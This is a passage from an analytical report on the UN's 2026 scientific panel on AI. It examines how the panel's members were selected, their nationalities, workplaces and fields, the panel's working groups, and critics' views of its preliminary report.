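The announcement took place on Wednesday 4 February, the date in the photo caption that Minkara (2026) used in an article for the UN's information centre in Washington. Some reports are dated 5 February. Guterres greeted the reporters with "Good afternoon", and noon in New York is 1 a.m. the next day in Manila and Kuala Lumpur. *Filipina Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and, Canadian tech pioneer Yoshua Bengio named* (2026), from the Malaysian newspaper The Star, has the later date at the top but puts the announcement on "Wednesday (Feb 4)" in its first sentence. *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech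 pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026), a dispatch from the news agency AFP, also has a dateline of 5 February and refers to Wednesday.

### How many people applied, and what were their chances?

The UN has given two figures for the number of applicants. Guterres spoke of "more than 2,600 applications" at the press conference and of more than 2,600 candidates on 12 February, and the FAQ has the same number. But in his letter, as Rappler quoted it, he gave the figure as "approximately 2,700 candidates".

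The simplest explanation is rounding. If the true number was 2,680, for instance, both descriptions would be correct. Or the UN may have received about 2,700 applications and later removed duplicates or those without a CV. The UN has not given an exact count, so "more than 2,600" is the safer figure.

About 1 in 65 applicants (1.5%) got a seat if 2,600 people applied, or about 1 in 68 if 2,700 did. Both rates are somewhat lower than for the High-Level Advisory Body in 2023, where about 1 in 51 nominees got a place.

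These are averages, and an individual's chances depended heavily on nationality. If 300 Americans had applied (an invented number), the limit of two members per nationality would have kept their average chance at 1 in 150 or lower, however good they were. A well-qualified applicant from a country with only five applicants competed with far fewer compatriots, although that country was not guaranteed a seat.

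According to the FAQ, the applications came from more than 140 countries. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, so more than 100 of those countries probably have no member. The exact number is uncertain because the UN has not said whether it counted applicants by citizenship or by residence. The distinction matters because many researchers in the field work abroad. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a member from Burkina Faso and a professor at the University of Luxembourg.

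### What the UN has not published

The UN's public account covers the beginning and the end of the process much better than the middle.

| Part of the process | What the UN has made public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Criteria, steps, deadline, approximate total, number of countries | Exact total, breakdown by country, gender or field |
| Review | The three bodies, and the order of merit before balance | Reviewers' names, scoring method, scores |
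| Final choice | The 40 names, with short biographies | Shortlist, reasons for individual choices, government nominations |

The UN has good reasons to keep some of this private. Many applicants would not want their employers to know that they had applied and failed, and a published score could affect a researcher's reputation for years. Revealing which member ranked 40th could also weaken the panel.

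Those reasons do not apply to totals, since a table of applicants by region and gender would identify almost nobody. Without one, it is hard to judge how much balancing the UN did. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. If half of the applicants were women, the UN needed no special effort to reach that result. If only a quarter were, about 1 in 34 women were selected, compared with 1 in 93 men. Either selection could be consistent with the resolution. The UN says only that the pool had "a broad geographic spread and multidisciplinary reach".

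Press coverage has not filled this gap, and one article added to the confusion. Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts* (2026) attributed expertise in machine learning, public health, human rights and other fields to the 2,600 applicants, but the transcript shows that Guterres was describing the 40 people on his list.

The case for publishing reviewers' names is less clear. Anonymity protects officials from lobbying while they are deciding, especially when governments have their own favourites, but it is less necessary once the decision is final. The Research Council of Finland, a public funder, published the names of the people who reviewed applications in its winter 2026 call, except for the 46 of 630 who withheld their consent. The UN could do something similar, or at least disclose how many reviewers took part and whether they were AI experts or administrators.

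The UN held an open question-and-answer meeting about the panel on 6 March 2026. The director of the AI centre at MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains diplomats, attended. The centre's account, *Anna Abramova Took Part in a UN Open Meeting* (2026), mentions "initial clarifications" on the panel's composition and mandate but gives no details about the review of applicants.

At the Assembly meeting on 12 February, Mexico's representative nevertheless praised the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind the selection, according to the UN press summary.

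### Which candidates had outside support?

The UN has not said which members governments nominated. The clearest public evidence concerns Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian on the panel. At the February meeting, Ukraine's representative referred to him as the expert "nominated by the Russian Federation". Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the UN's press summary contains no Russian reply.

Official congratulations are weaker evidence, because a ministry can celebrate a citizen it never nominated. The day after the vote, the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regarding the Election of Prof. Dr. Melahat Bilge Demirköz* (2026) welcomed the physicist's appointment as proof of the importance Türkiye attaches to the field. Without a list of nominations, it is impossible to tell whether government support improved an applicant's chances, one of the main things states had argued about in 2025.

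Support from civil society was easier to see. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, backed five candidates, none of whom became a member. Two of the five, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria, had already served on the High-Level Advisory Body, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page. They had helped write the proposal for the panel.

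The limit of two members per nationality may have counted against Nelson, who is American. The two American seats went to the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, so Guterres could have added her only by dropping one of them. The limit does not explain why Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, was left out, because the panel has only one South African, Vukosi Marivate. He and Ruttkamp-Bloem both work at the University of Pretoria, but the rules allow two members from the same institution, so Guterres could have proposed both. The UN has not explained why he didn't.

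## Which countries do the members come from, and where do they work?

The UN lists 37 nationalities among the 40 members, and each of its five regional groups has at least three people on the panel. Western countries have the most members, with 15, a far larger share than they have of UN member states. Their lead is even larger when members are counted by workplace, because many members from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean work at universities in North America and Europe. At least seven members work mainly in the United States, but the UN lists only two as American.

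### The 40 members

The information in the table comes from the United Nations members page, except for Haitao Song's employer, which the UN does not name. NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* describes Song as president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Where a member has two posts that seem equally important, the table lists both.

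| Regional group | Member | Nationality | Main workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft AI for Good Lab, Kenya |
| Africa | Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg |
| Africa | Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University, United States |
| Africa | Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS (country not stated) |
| Africa | Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zurich, Switzerland |
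| Africa | Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | University of Pretoria, South Africa |
| Africa | Joyce Nakatumba Nabende | Uganda | Makerere University, Uganda |
| Africa | Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University, Canada |
| Asia-Pacific | Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | New York University Abu Dhabi |
| Asia-Pacific | Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University, United States |
| Asia-Pacific | Juho Kim | Republic of Korea | KAIST, Republic of Korea |
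| Asia-Pacific | Bilal Mateen | Pakistan | PATH, a global health organisation (country not stated) |
| Asia-Pacific | Yutaka Matsuo | Japan | University of Tokyo, Japan |
| Asia-Pacific | Balaraman Ravindran | India | Indian Institute of Technology Madras, India |
| Asia-Pacific | Maria Ressa (Co-Chair) | Philippines | Rappler, Philippines; Columbia University, United States |
| Asia-Pacific | Haitao Song | China | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, China |
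| Asia-Pacific | Leslie Teo | Singapore | AI Singapore |
| Asia-Pacific | Jian Wang | China | Zhejiang Lab, China |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Loreto Bravo | Chile | Universidad del Desarrollo, Chile |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Carlos Coello Coello | Mexico | Not stated |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Teresa Ludermir | Brazil | Federal University of Pernambuco, Brazil |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis, United States |
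| Eastern Europe | Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University, United States |
| Eastern Europe | Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Sberbank, Russia |
| Eastern Europe | Piotr Sankowski | Poland | IDEAS Research Institute, Poland |
| Western Europe and others | Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind, France |
| Western Europe and others | Yoshua Bengio (Co-Chair) | Canada | Université de Montréal, Canada |
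| Western Europe and others | Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | University of Vienna, Austria |
| Western Europe and others | Melahat Bilge Demirköz | Türkiye | Middle East Technical University, Türkiye |
| Western Europe and others | Anna Korhonen | Finland | University of Cambridge, United Kingdom |
| Western Europe and others | Vipin Kumar | United States | University of Minnesota, United States |
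| Western Europe and others | Sonia Livingstone | United Kingdom | London School of Economics, United Kingdom |
| Western Europe and others | Qinghua Lu | Australia | CSIRO, the national science agency, Australia |
| Western Europe and others | Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta (country not stated) |
| Western Europe and others | Román Orús | Spain | Multiverse Computing, Spain |
| Western Europe and others | Martha Palmer | United States | University of Colorado Boulder, United States |
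| Western Europe and others | Johanna Pirker | Austria | Technical University of Munich, Germany; Graz University of Technology, Austria |
| Western Europe and others | Lior Rokach | Israel | Ben-Gurion University, Israel |
| Western Europe and others | Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce and Stanford University, United States |
| Western Europe and others | Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Germany; ETH Zurich, Switzerland |

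The panel's 40 members are of 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most allowed, and the other 34 countries have one each. A list of countries that IISD, a sustainable development institute, compiled in February shows the same distribution.

In June 2026, Co-Chair Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel consisted of "40 people from 33 countries", according to the automatic record by UN Transcripts. She did not explain the figure. The panel's report, published less than two weeks later, lists the same 37 nationalities as the members page.

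The UN lists only one nationality for each member, so its list omits any second one. It lists Rita Orji as Nigerian, but IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel* calls her one of two Canadians on the panel, alongside Bengio. IDRC is a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. Even if Orji counted for both countries, Canada would be within the limit.

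### How the regions compare

Resolution 79/325 requires geographical balance but does not mention the UN's regional groups. The groups are still a sensible way to measure that balance because states formed them to share seats in UN bodies fairly, as the United Nations' *Groups of Member States* explains.

The United States belongs to none of the UN's regional groups, and Türkiye takes part in two. The UN counts both countries in the Western group for elections, according to the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*, and the next table does the same. Its third column shows how many of the 40 seats each group would have if seats were allocated in proportion to its number of member states.

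| Regional group | Member states | Proportional seats | Actual members | States with a member | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 6 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 40 | 37 | 19 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional share of seats, and every other group has less than its share. Almost half of the Western states have a national on the panel, compared with about one in seven states elsewhere.

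An equal split of the panel's 40 seats, as the zero draft had planned for the elected committee, would give each regional group eight. Africa has eight, Asia-Pacific has ten, and Eastern Europe and Latin America have well under eight each. If seats followed population, Asia-Pacific would have more than 20, because it has over half of the world's people. The Western group is overrepresented by all three methods.

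The limit of two members per nationality does little to prevent this, because it applies to each country separately. The European Union's 27 states have ten panel members in total, as many as the whole Asia-Pacific group. Indonesia and Bangladesh have none, despite a combined population of several hundred million. Kenya, which represented the Group of 77 in the negotiations, also has none.

AI development is unevenly spread too. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Companies in these two countries also develop almost all leading general-purpose models. But this concentration can't explain why Western Europe did so much better than Latin America. That difference could have come from the pool of applicants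 or from the review.

At the February meeting, Mexico welcomed the panel's "solid balance" in geographic and other perspectives, according to the UN press summary. Mexico is outside the Western group and has a national on the panel.

The panel is closer to balanced on gender, with 19 women and 21 men. The share of women varies by region, from three of the ten Asia-Pacific members to three of the four from Latin America and the Caribbean, but the groups are too small for these differences to mean much.

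### Where the members work

At least 11 members work mainly outside the country under which the UN lists them. Five of them work in the United States: Dieng, Heidari, Korolova, Ottley and Savarese. The other six work in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada, the United Kingdom, Austria and Kenya. The two American members bring the number in the United States to seven.

Another 22 work in their own country, and Ressa, Pirker and Schölkopf have posts in two countries. The remaining four are harder to place because the UN does not name an employer for Coello Coello or say where Dramé, Mateen and Nickel work. Meta and PATH are American organisations with staff abroad, so the employer's name does not show which country a member works in.

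Kherroubi Garcia (2026) gives a higher count for the United States in *Tech Futures*, a column published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. From public information about the members, he counted nine in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. He does not name them, but his totals fit if he put Ressa and Nickel in the United States, and Dramé and Mateen in the United Kingdom. Seven is the safer minimum for the United States, and nine is plausible if Ressa's post at Columbia counts as her main one.

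When members are counted by workplace instead of nationality, the Western group rises from 15 to at least 21, and Kherroubi Garcia's placements would raise it to 25. Africa drops from eight to three, or four if Dramé works there. China stays at two, because both of its members work there and no other member clearly does.

Nineteen panel members are nationals of countries in the Group of 77 and China. Ten of them clearly work in a developing country. Six others, from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal, work mainly at universities in rich countries. Four members come from countries that the UN classes as least developed (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda), but only Nakatumba Nabende works mainly in one.

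The panel's gender balance also depends partly on members who moved abroad. Seven of the 11 members who work mainly abroad are women, including three of the five African women (Dieng, El-Assady and Orji). If the selectors had considered only people working in their home countries, they might have found it harder to reach 19 women, although the 2,600 applicants may well have included other women who work in theirs.

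American influence looks even greater if members are counted by employer. Five members outside the United States also work mainly for American or American-owned employers: Tadesse at Microsoft in Kenya, Barral in Paris at a company owned by Google's parent, Nickel at Meta, Mateen at PATH, and Alhanai at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. Adding the seven in the United States brings the total to 12 of the panel's 40 members.

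### The limit on affiliations

No more than two members may share an affiliation, and two universities reach that limit. Dieng and Korolova are both at Princeton, and El-Assady and Schölkopf are both professors at ETH Zurich.

Two members work at Princeton, the same number as China has on the panel, but neither of the two at Princeton counts as American. Another two work at ETH Zurich, though no member counts as Swiss. The rules limit how many members may share a nationality or an employer, but not how many may work in the same country.

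Resolution 79/325 does not define "affiliation", but counting funding programmes as well as employers would be a strained reading. A shared funder has less control over researchers than a shared employer, and a rule that counted funders could exclude many people in countries with few sources of research money. Under that reading, Bissyandé, Marivate and Nakatumba Nabende would exceed the limit, because all three lead African laboratories in a programme that IDRC runs with the British government.

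### Is nationality a good measure of balance?

The case against it starts from working conditions. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, Danish (2026), who works at the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, argues that most developing countries engage with AI "very differently" from large, advanced economies because they have little digital infrastructure, few digital skills and weak data governance. Danish does not discuss where the members work, but the argument is relevant to that question. A Senegalese professor at Princeton may know Senegal well, but she does not have to run her laboratory with the computing power and research budget available in Dakar.

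Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* makes a sharper version of this point. Its writer saw the same pattern while working at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where officials from developing countries held senior posts but their countries often lacked the scientists and institutions to use that influence. The article argues that inclusion on the AI panel works through "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity", so the members' countries seem to be represented even though those countries' universities and research systems often are not.

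The article wrongly says that the members come from 40 countries. It also says that more than two-thirds come from the global North or have a second nationality there, but readers cannot check this because it doesn't list the dual nationals. The evidence supports its claim that most members are affiliated with institutions in the North or with multinational technology companies. At least 20 work in Western-group countries other than Türkiye, and Tadesse works for Microsoft and Nickel for Meta.

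Kherroubi Garcia sees the same shift towards rich countries and links it to Africa's "brain drain", but he does not think the panel is worse for it. He argues that people who emigrate keep their identities and gain the experience of living in more than one country. Many also keep working ties with home, which a count by main workplace leaves out. Bissyandé, for example, is counted under Luxembourg but also leads research at a centre in Burkina Faso. He told IDRC that he would bring "the realities and aspirations of our communities" to the panel.

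Nationality also has practical advantages over place of work. The UN can check it from a passport, and it rarely changes during a three-year term, whereas a member can take a job in another country at any time. The European Commission also uses nationality for its own AI panel.

Governments also care where the members come from. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Tony Oweke writes that governments grant legitimacy to institutions they see as "representative of diverse national contexts", and having a national on the panel is the most visible sign of that. At the June briefing, Brazil's delegate said his country was pleased with Teresa Ludermir's appointment, although she does not represent Brazil.

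Limiting members by workplace instead of nationality could also hurt the countries it was meant to help. If no more than two members could work in the same country, at least five of the seven in the United States would have to leave. If the two Americans stayed, the panel would lose its only members from Iran, Italy, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The member from Saint Kitts and Nevis is also the only one from the Caribbean. The UN might find replacements who work in those countries, but the resolution would not require it to.

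Nationality is therefore a reasonable basis for a limit, but it is weak evidence that the panel understands conditions in poorer countries. The UN goes too far when it suggests in its FAQ that the membership rules ensure a "meaningful voice" for historically underrepresented regions. It could make the claim easier to judge by publishing each member's country of work next to their nationality.

The resolution requires one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Ressa, a Filipina who co-founded a news site in the Philippines, meets the second condition even though she is a professor in New York. But the word "from" would also allow a Co-Chair who had spent an entire career abroad.

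Some governments have begun to ask about more than the members' nationalities. At an Assembly meeting in June, the EU asked how the panel would take account of research agendas from "less resourced institutions", including those in developing countries. Bengio had said earlier in the meeting that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. This could bring in researchers who work in places where few members do, without changing the panel's membership.

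## Which fields do the members cover?

Most members are computer scientists. Going by their UN biographies, 22 of the 40 work mainly on AI methods, 12 apply AI or work on its safety and infrastructure, and six deal with its ethics, governance or effects on people. The panel has only one or two specialists each in health, cybersecurity and children's rights, and even less expertise in economics and law. Critics argue that the choice of members skewed the preliminary report towards the dangers of the most advanced AI. They are partly right, although members who work on other subjects also influenced the report.

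### Three groups of unequal size

The United Nations divides the members' backgrounds into three groups, which are core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and AI policy, ethics and impact. It does not say which members belong to each, so the table's groupings are an interpretation of the biographies, based on the first specific subject in each one. Members whom the UN describes only as experts in AI, data science or computer science count as core technical. So do those who study how people interact with AI, because the UN listed that subject under "artificial intelligence" in its open call.

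| UN group | Main field | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core technical AI (22) | Machine learning, algorithms and other methods | Alhanai, Bengio, Coello Coello, Heidari, Ludermir, Orús, Sankowski, Savarese, Schölkopf | 9 |
| | Language | Korhonen, Palmer, Teo | 3 |
| | Interaction between people and computers | El-Assady, Kim, Orji, Ottley | 4 |
| | No narrower field given | Bissyandé, Bravo, Marivate, Matsuo, Nakatumba Nabende, Pirker | 6 |
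| Applied AI, safety and infrastructure (12) | Natural sciences and environment | Demirköz, Dieng, Dramé, Kumar | 4 |
| | Safety and responsible AI | Lu, Nickel, Ravindran | 3 |
| | Health | Barral, Mateen | 2 |
| | Cybersecurity | Rokach | 1 |
| | Cloud computing | Wang | 1 |
| | Social and development projects | Tadesse | 1 |
| Policy, ethics and impact (6) | Governance | Neznamov, Song | 2 |
| | Children's rights | Livingstone | 1 |
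| | Journalism and information integrity | Ressa | 1 |
| | Philosophy | Coeckelbergh | 1 |
| | Effects of AI on society | Korolova | 1 |

The rule alone did not settle a few placements. Bengio's biography gives no research field, but he shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Dramé is listed under environment because of her company's name, CoastGIS. Song could also be listed under applied AI, since the UN describes him as linking technical innovation with policy and industry.

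Other members have work that fits two groups. Heidari has a joint post in machine learning and societal computing, Orji works on "equitable, and responsible AI", Ravindran heads a centre for responsible AI, and Nickel studies the democratic governance and safety of advanced AI. Counting all four in the policy group would increase it from six members to ten, but half the panel would still be in the core technical group.

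The UN has also changed its categories since the open call, which put "safety & alignment" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with the core technical subjects. The members page now puts safety with applied AI. Under the open call's categories, the technical group would have up to 25 members.

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, also found a "clear bias towards computer science and engineering". Outside those two subjects, he counted two physicists and one member each for philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. If he counted everyone once, that leaves 32 computer scientists and engineers. He seems to have classified members by what they studied rather than what they do now, which would explain why his list includes English but not journalism.

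### The fields Guterres named

When Guterres announced the list, he gave six examples of the nominees' expertise without attaching names. Some examples are easier to match with members than others.

Machine learning is the easiest field to match to members. Schölkopf, Ludermir and Bengio are clear examples, and many others use it in their work. Bilal Mateen matches public health, as he trained as a physician and has led more than $250 million in research and projects in digital health and AI. Lior Rokach is the only clear match for cybersecurity, and he also applies machine learning to healthcare and bioinformatics.

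"Childhood development" probably refers to Sonia Livingstone, though her field, children's rights in digital settings, is different from the study of how children grow and learn. Her work also covers human rights, as does Maria Ressa's, though the UN describes Ressa as an advocate for human rights and press freedom rather than a scholar of them.

Data governance, which covers who may collect, use and share data, is the field the members match least closely. No member's biography mentions it. Andrei Neznamov comes closest because he works on AI governance, and several of the data scientists probably deal with data governance in practice.

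### What is thin or missing

Ressa described a more varied panel to the Assembly in June, calling her colleagues "physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers, economists", according to UN Transcripts. The biographies, however, show only one philosopher, one journalist, one physician and one former economist.

The former economist is Leslie Teo, once chief economist of GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. He now leads work on SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia. None of the biographies mentions research on labour markets. Some of the technical members can still contribute. In UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, Lennon and Mohamed describe Mennatallah El-Assady's research on cooperation between people and AI as useful for the panel's work on jobs and health. But studying how radiologists work with an AI tool doesn't by itself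 show how the tool will affect their wages.

The economics chapter of the preliminary report has slips that another economist might have caught. It puts roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to over 60% of jobs, moves the starting year to 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. The chapter also gives 1.2% a year as a median forecast of AI's contribution to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital. But a footnote gives the same figure for all growth in productivity, not just the part due to AI. Haste could also explain these slips, because the members had only about three months.

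Law is also poorly represented, although the open call mentioned international law. Kherroubi Garcia counted one lawyer, whom he does not name. This may be Neznamov, who chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. One working group's subject includes education and agriculture, but neither is the main field in any member's biography. Nor is biosecurity, although the panel lists the misuse of biology and chemistry among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

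The panel also has few people from the companies that build the most capable models. Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind and Maximilian Nickel at Meta. The biographies list nobody at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, or at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have by far the highest revenues of the AI companies in the preliminary report's chart. Tadesse leads a laboratory for social projects at Microsoft, and Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, a business software company.

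This matters because, as the panel points out, government experts mostly see the test results that companies choose to share. Appointing more company employees would not fully solve the problem, since confidentiality agreements would limit what they could tell the panel. They would also bring more conflicts of interest.

The gaps break no rule, because the resolution calls for an interdisciplinary perspective but lists no required disciplines, and a panel of 40 cannot cover every field. Members can also get help. The preliminary report credits nine UN staff as rapporteurs, two of them from the UN human rights office, but does not explain what they did. The resolution also allows the panel to consult outside specialists informally, which would raise fewer worries about UN influence than relying on UN staff.

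### The seven working groups

The panel divided its work by policy question rather than academic discipline. Bengio told the Assembly on 19 June that the members had chosen the seven themes together, looking for the most pressing subjects on which governments could cooperate. Each member then ranked the groups and chose one.

The members worried about overlap and groups working in isolation, so they unanimously agreed to open every group's drafts, meetings and decisions to the whole panel. A volunteer facilitator in each group kept to the schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at the weekly meeting of all 40 members. Bengio said facilitators had no extra say in the discussions. The editorial group also let any member attend its meetings. By the time the report was finished, the panel had met online more than 60 times and once in person for three days.

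The next table gives the approximate page count of each group's chapter in the preliminary report, including charts and case studies. Bengio did not say who joined which group, so the last column is inferred from the members' biographies and is not a list of participants.

| Working group | Pages | Members with closely related expertise |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | Bengio, Ludermir, Schölkopf and many others |
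| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Barral, Dieng, Kumar, Mateen |
| Economic implications | 1½ | Teo |
| Security, systems and environment | 2½ | Dramé, Nickel, Rokach |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Korolova, Ressa |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | 2½ | Korhonen, Livingstone |
| Management, governance and reliability | 2½ | Lu, Neznamov, Song |

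The longest chapter covers the subject with the most specialists and the shortest covers the one with the fewest, but the pattern is rough, since human rights got three pages despite having few specialists. Research on AI's economic effects is also still unsettled, which may have left the members with less to report.

Letting members choose their own group was quick and probably good for morale, but it made the balance of the groups depend on the members' interests. Bengio described no rule, for instance, that would have moved some of the technical specialists to economics if most of them had preferred the science group.

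### Did the members' research shape the report's priorities?

A week after the Panel's preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that members' research interests had probably shaped it. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report emphasizes frontier AI (the most capable models) and catastrophic risk. They think it covers the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. They write that these emphases "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members".

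They object that the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who took part. They do not name the members or doubt their integrity. Dignum served on the High-Level Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea of one. The article is mainly about independence and also criticises the panel's disclosure of interests and funding.

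The chapter lengths do not support the charge of thin treatment. The two chapters on rights, democracy, culture and children take up about five and a half pages. The security chapter, which also covers AI's environmental impact, is less than half as long. The executive summary's section on risks also begins with harms that are already happening, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, and covers catastrophic outcomes later, in a paragraph about the future.

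But the number of pages is a crude measure of emphasis. In the United Nations report, the panel calls foundation models and general-purpose AI its "main topic". It also calls AI agents a "step change" for governance and lists loss of control first among their consequences. On the report's web page, the panel puts its warning about safeguards at the centre. A minister who read only the headlines would come away thinking mostly about frontier AI, so Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case on prominence than on coverage.

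The references are a more direct test of whether members' own work influenced the text. The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is Bengio, at least seven times. One citation supports the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. It appears in both the executive summary and the governance chapter. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, credits "several members" of its community with contributing to the report but does not describe what they did.

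The panel also drew on research by members other than Bengio. It repeatedly cites a study that Anna Korhonen co-wrote on the languages AI leaves behind, including for the estimate that more than 1,000 languages are ready for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. A full-page explanation of why chatbots write fluently but get facts wrong is based on an article by Bernhard Schölkopf and a co-author. A section on how AI can erode "shared reality" is close in subject to Ressa's work on disinformation.

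So members' research did influence the report, but in more directions than Tucker and colleagues suggest. Some of this is unavoidable, because experts know their own field's literature best, and the UN chose them for that knowledge. A match between a member's work and the report's content also doesn't prove that the member pushed to include it. For example, many researchers outside the panel would also have given AI agents a prominent place in a report written in 2026.

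The panel's process probably limited any one person's influence, since all the members could follow every draft and the final text needed broad agreement. Bengio said in his briefing that the members chose the themes together, based on their relevance to policy, but he did not explain how they decided which findings deserved the most attention. He spoke before the criticism appeared, and the panel does not seem to have answered it publicly since. A short account of how it ranked its findings would settle much of the dispute.

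Another complaint from Tucker and colleagues is more consistent with the panel's membership. They say the panel dwells on how inadequate governance frameworks are instead of building on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The panel does mention some existing law, including an EU requirement to report serious incidents. But with more lawyers, it might well have given a fuller account of what these laws require and how well they work.

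Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that this could weaken accountability in the policies that governments base on it. The definition does describe machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning their makers, which is natural wording for computer scientists. But elsewhere the panel writes that private firms control many of the choices about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio himself praises a passage that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

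The panel's first thematic brief, on losing control of AI agents, fits the critics' view of its priorities, but a later one, on how countries can build their own capacity to use AI, does not. The UN Innovation Network (UNIN), a network of UN staff, summarised the later brief in November. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries do not need to develop frontier models to benefit from AI, and that AI built for specific tasks in health and agriculture has already helped. It also warned that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. Neither brief's subject was among the examples of future briefs that the panel gave in July, which included the environment and child safety.

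## Who are the best-known members?

Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio are by far the best-known members. CTV News opened its report on the list with their names, and the panel elected them Co-Chairs a month later. Most of the other 38 are well known only in their own field or country, such as Tuka Alhanai, an Emirati computer engineer whose government presented her appointment as a national achievement.

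### Maria Ressa

Ressa reported from Southeast Asia for CNN for almost two decades before she co-founded the news site Rappler in 2012. Rappler investigated President Rodrigo Duterte's violent campaign against drugs and the fake social media accounts that promoted him. The Philippine authorities brought several legal cases against her. In 2021 she shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian journalist Dmitry Muratov for defending freedom of expression.

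Her views on AI come partly from that experience. She told the General Assembly in June that she had received an average of 90 hate messages an hour, followed by "lawfare", the use of legal cases to wear someone down. "My government is no longer trying to jail me now," she added, according to UN Transcripts.

Ressa counts the systems that choose what people see on social media as the first generation of AI. Interviewed by Kawamori (2026) in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, she said these systems made lies spread faster, especially lies "laced with fear, anger and hate". She calls this an "information Armageddon", arguing that people who cannot tell fact from fiction cannot have a democracy, and that countries without shared facts cannot solve common problems such as climate change.

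Researchers still disagree about how much of the spread of false stories is due to algorithms and how much to users, who often choose to share them. Her claim that every other problem depends on this one is harder to defend, since governments signed arms control treaties during the Cold War despite widespread propaganda.

Rappler announced in a video report that its chief executive had been elected Co-Chair. The Philippine government's delegate made a short statement at the June briefing, thanking both Co-Chairs and then discussing jobs, disinformation and the gap between rich and poor countries.

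The resolution has no rule on dual nationality, which matters in Ressa's case. The UN lists her as Filipino, but Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* calls her a dual citizen, and she is also American. If the UN counted every nationality a member holds, she would be the panel's third American, exceeding the limit of two.

### Why is a journalist on a scientific panel?

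The resolution allows it, because paragraph 3 accepts expertise in fields related to AI and sets no minimum qualification.

The best reason to include Ressa is that disinformation is one of the subjects governments most want the panel to cover. In June, Brazil called information integrity "one of the most urgent priorities", and Latvia asked whether the report would cover generative AI's effects on it. A computer scientist can measure how a platform ranks posts, but Ressa has run a newsroom that a coordinated campaign targeted, so she may notice harms that the platforms' data would not show.

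She can also write for people outside the field. The panel's main readers are diplomats and officials, many with no technical training. Ressa told them the report would be "rigorous but accessible".

On the other hand, the panel's job is to weigh published studies, which requires judging whether a sample was large enough or a method supports its conclusion. Journalists are more used to working with documents and witnesses. Ressa had also reached firm conclusions about technology companies long before she joined. In June, India asked the panel to preserve its "independent scientific and technical character", though it did not criticise her. A government that disliked the panel's findings could point to a campaigning Co-Chair as a reason to ignore them.

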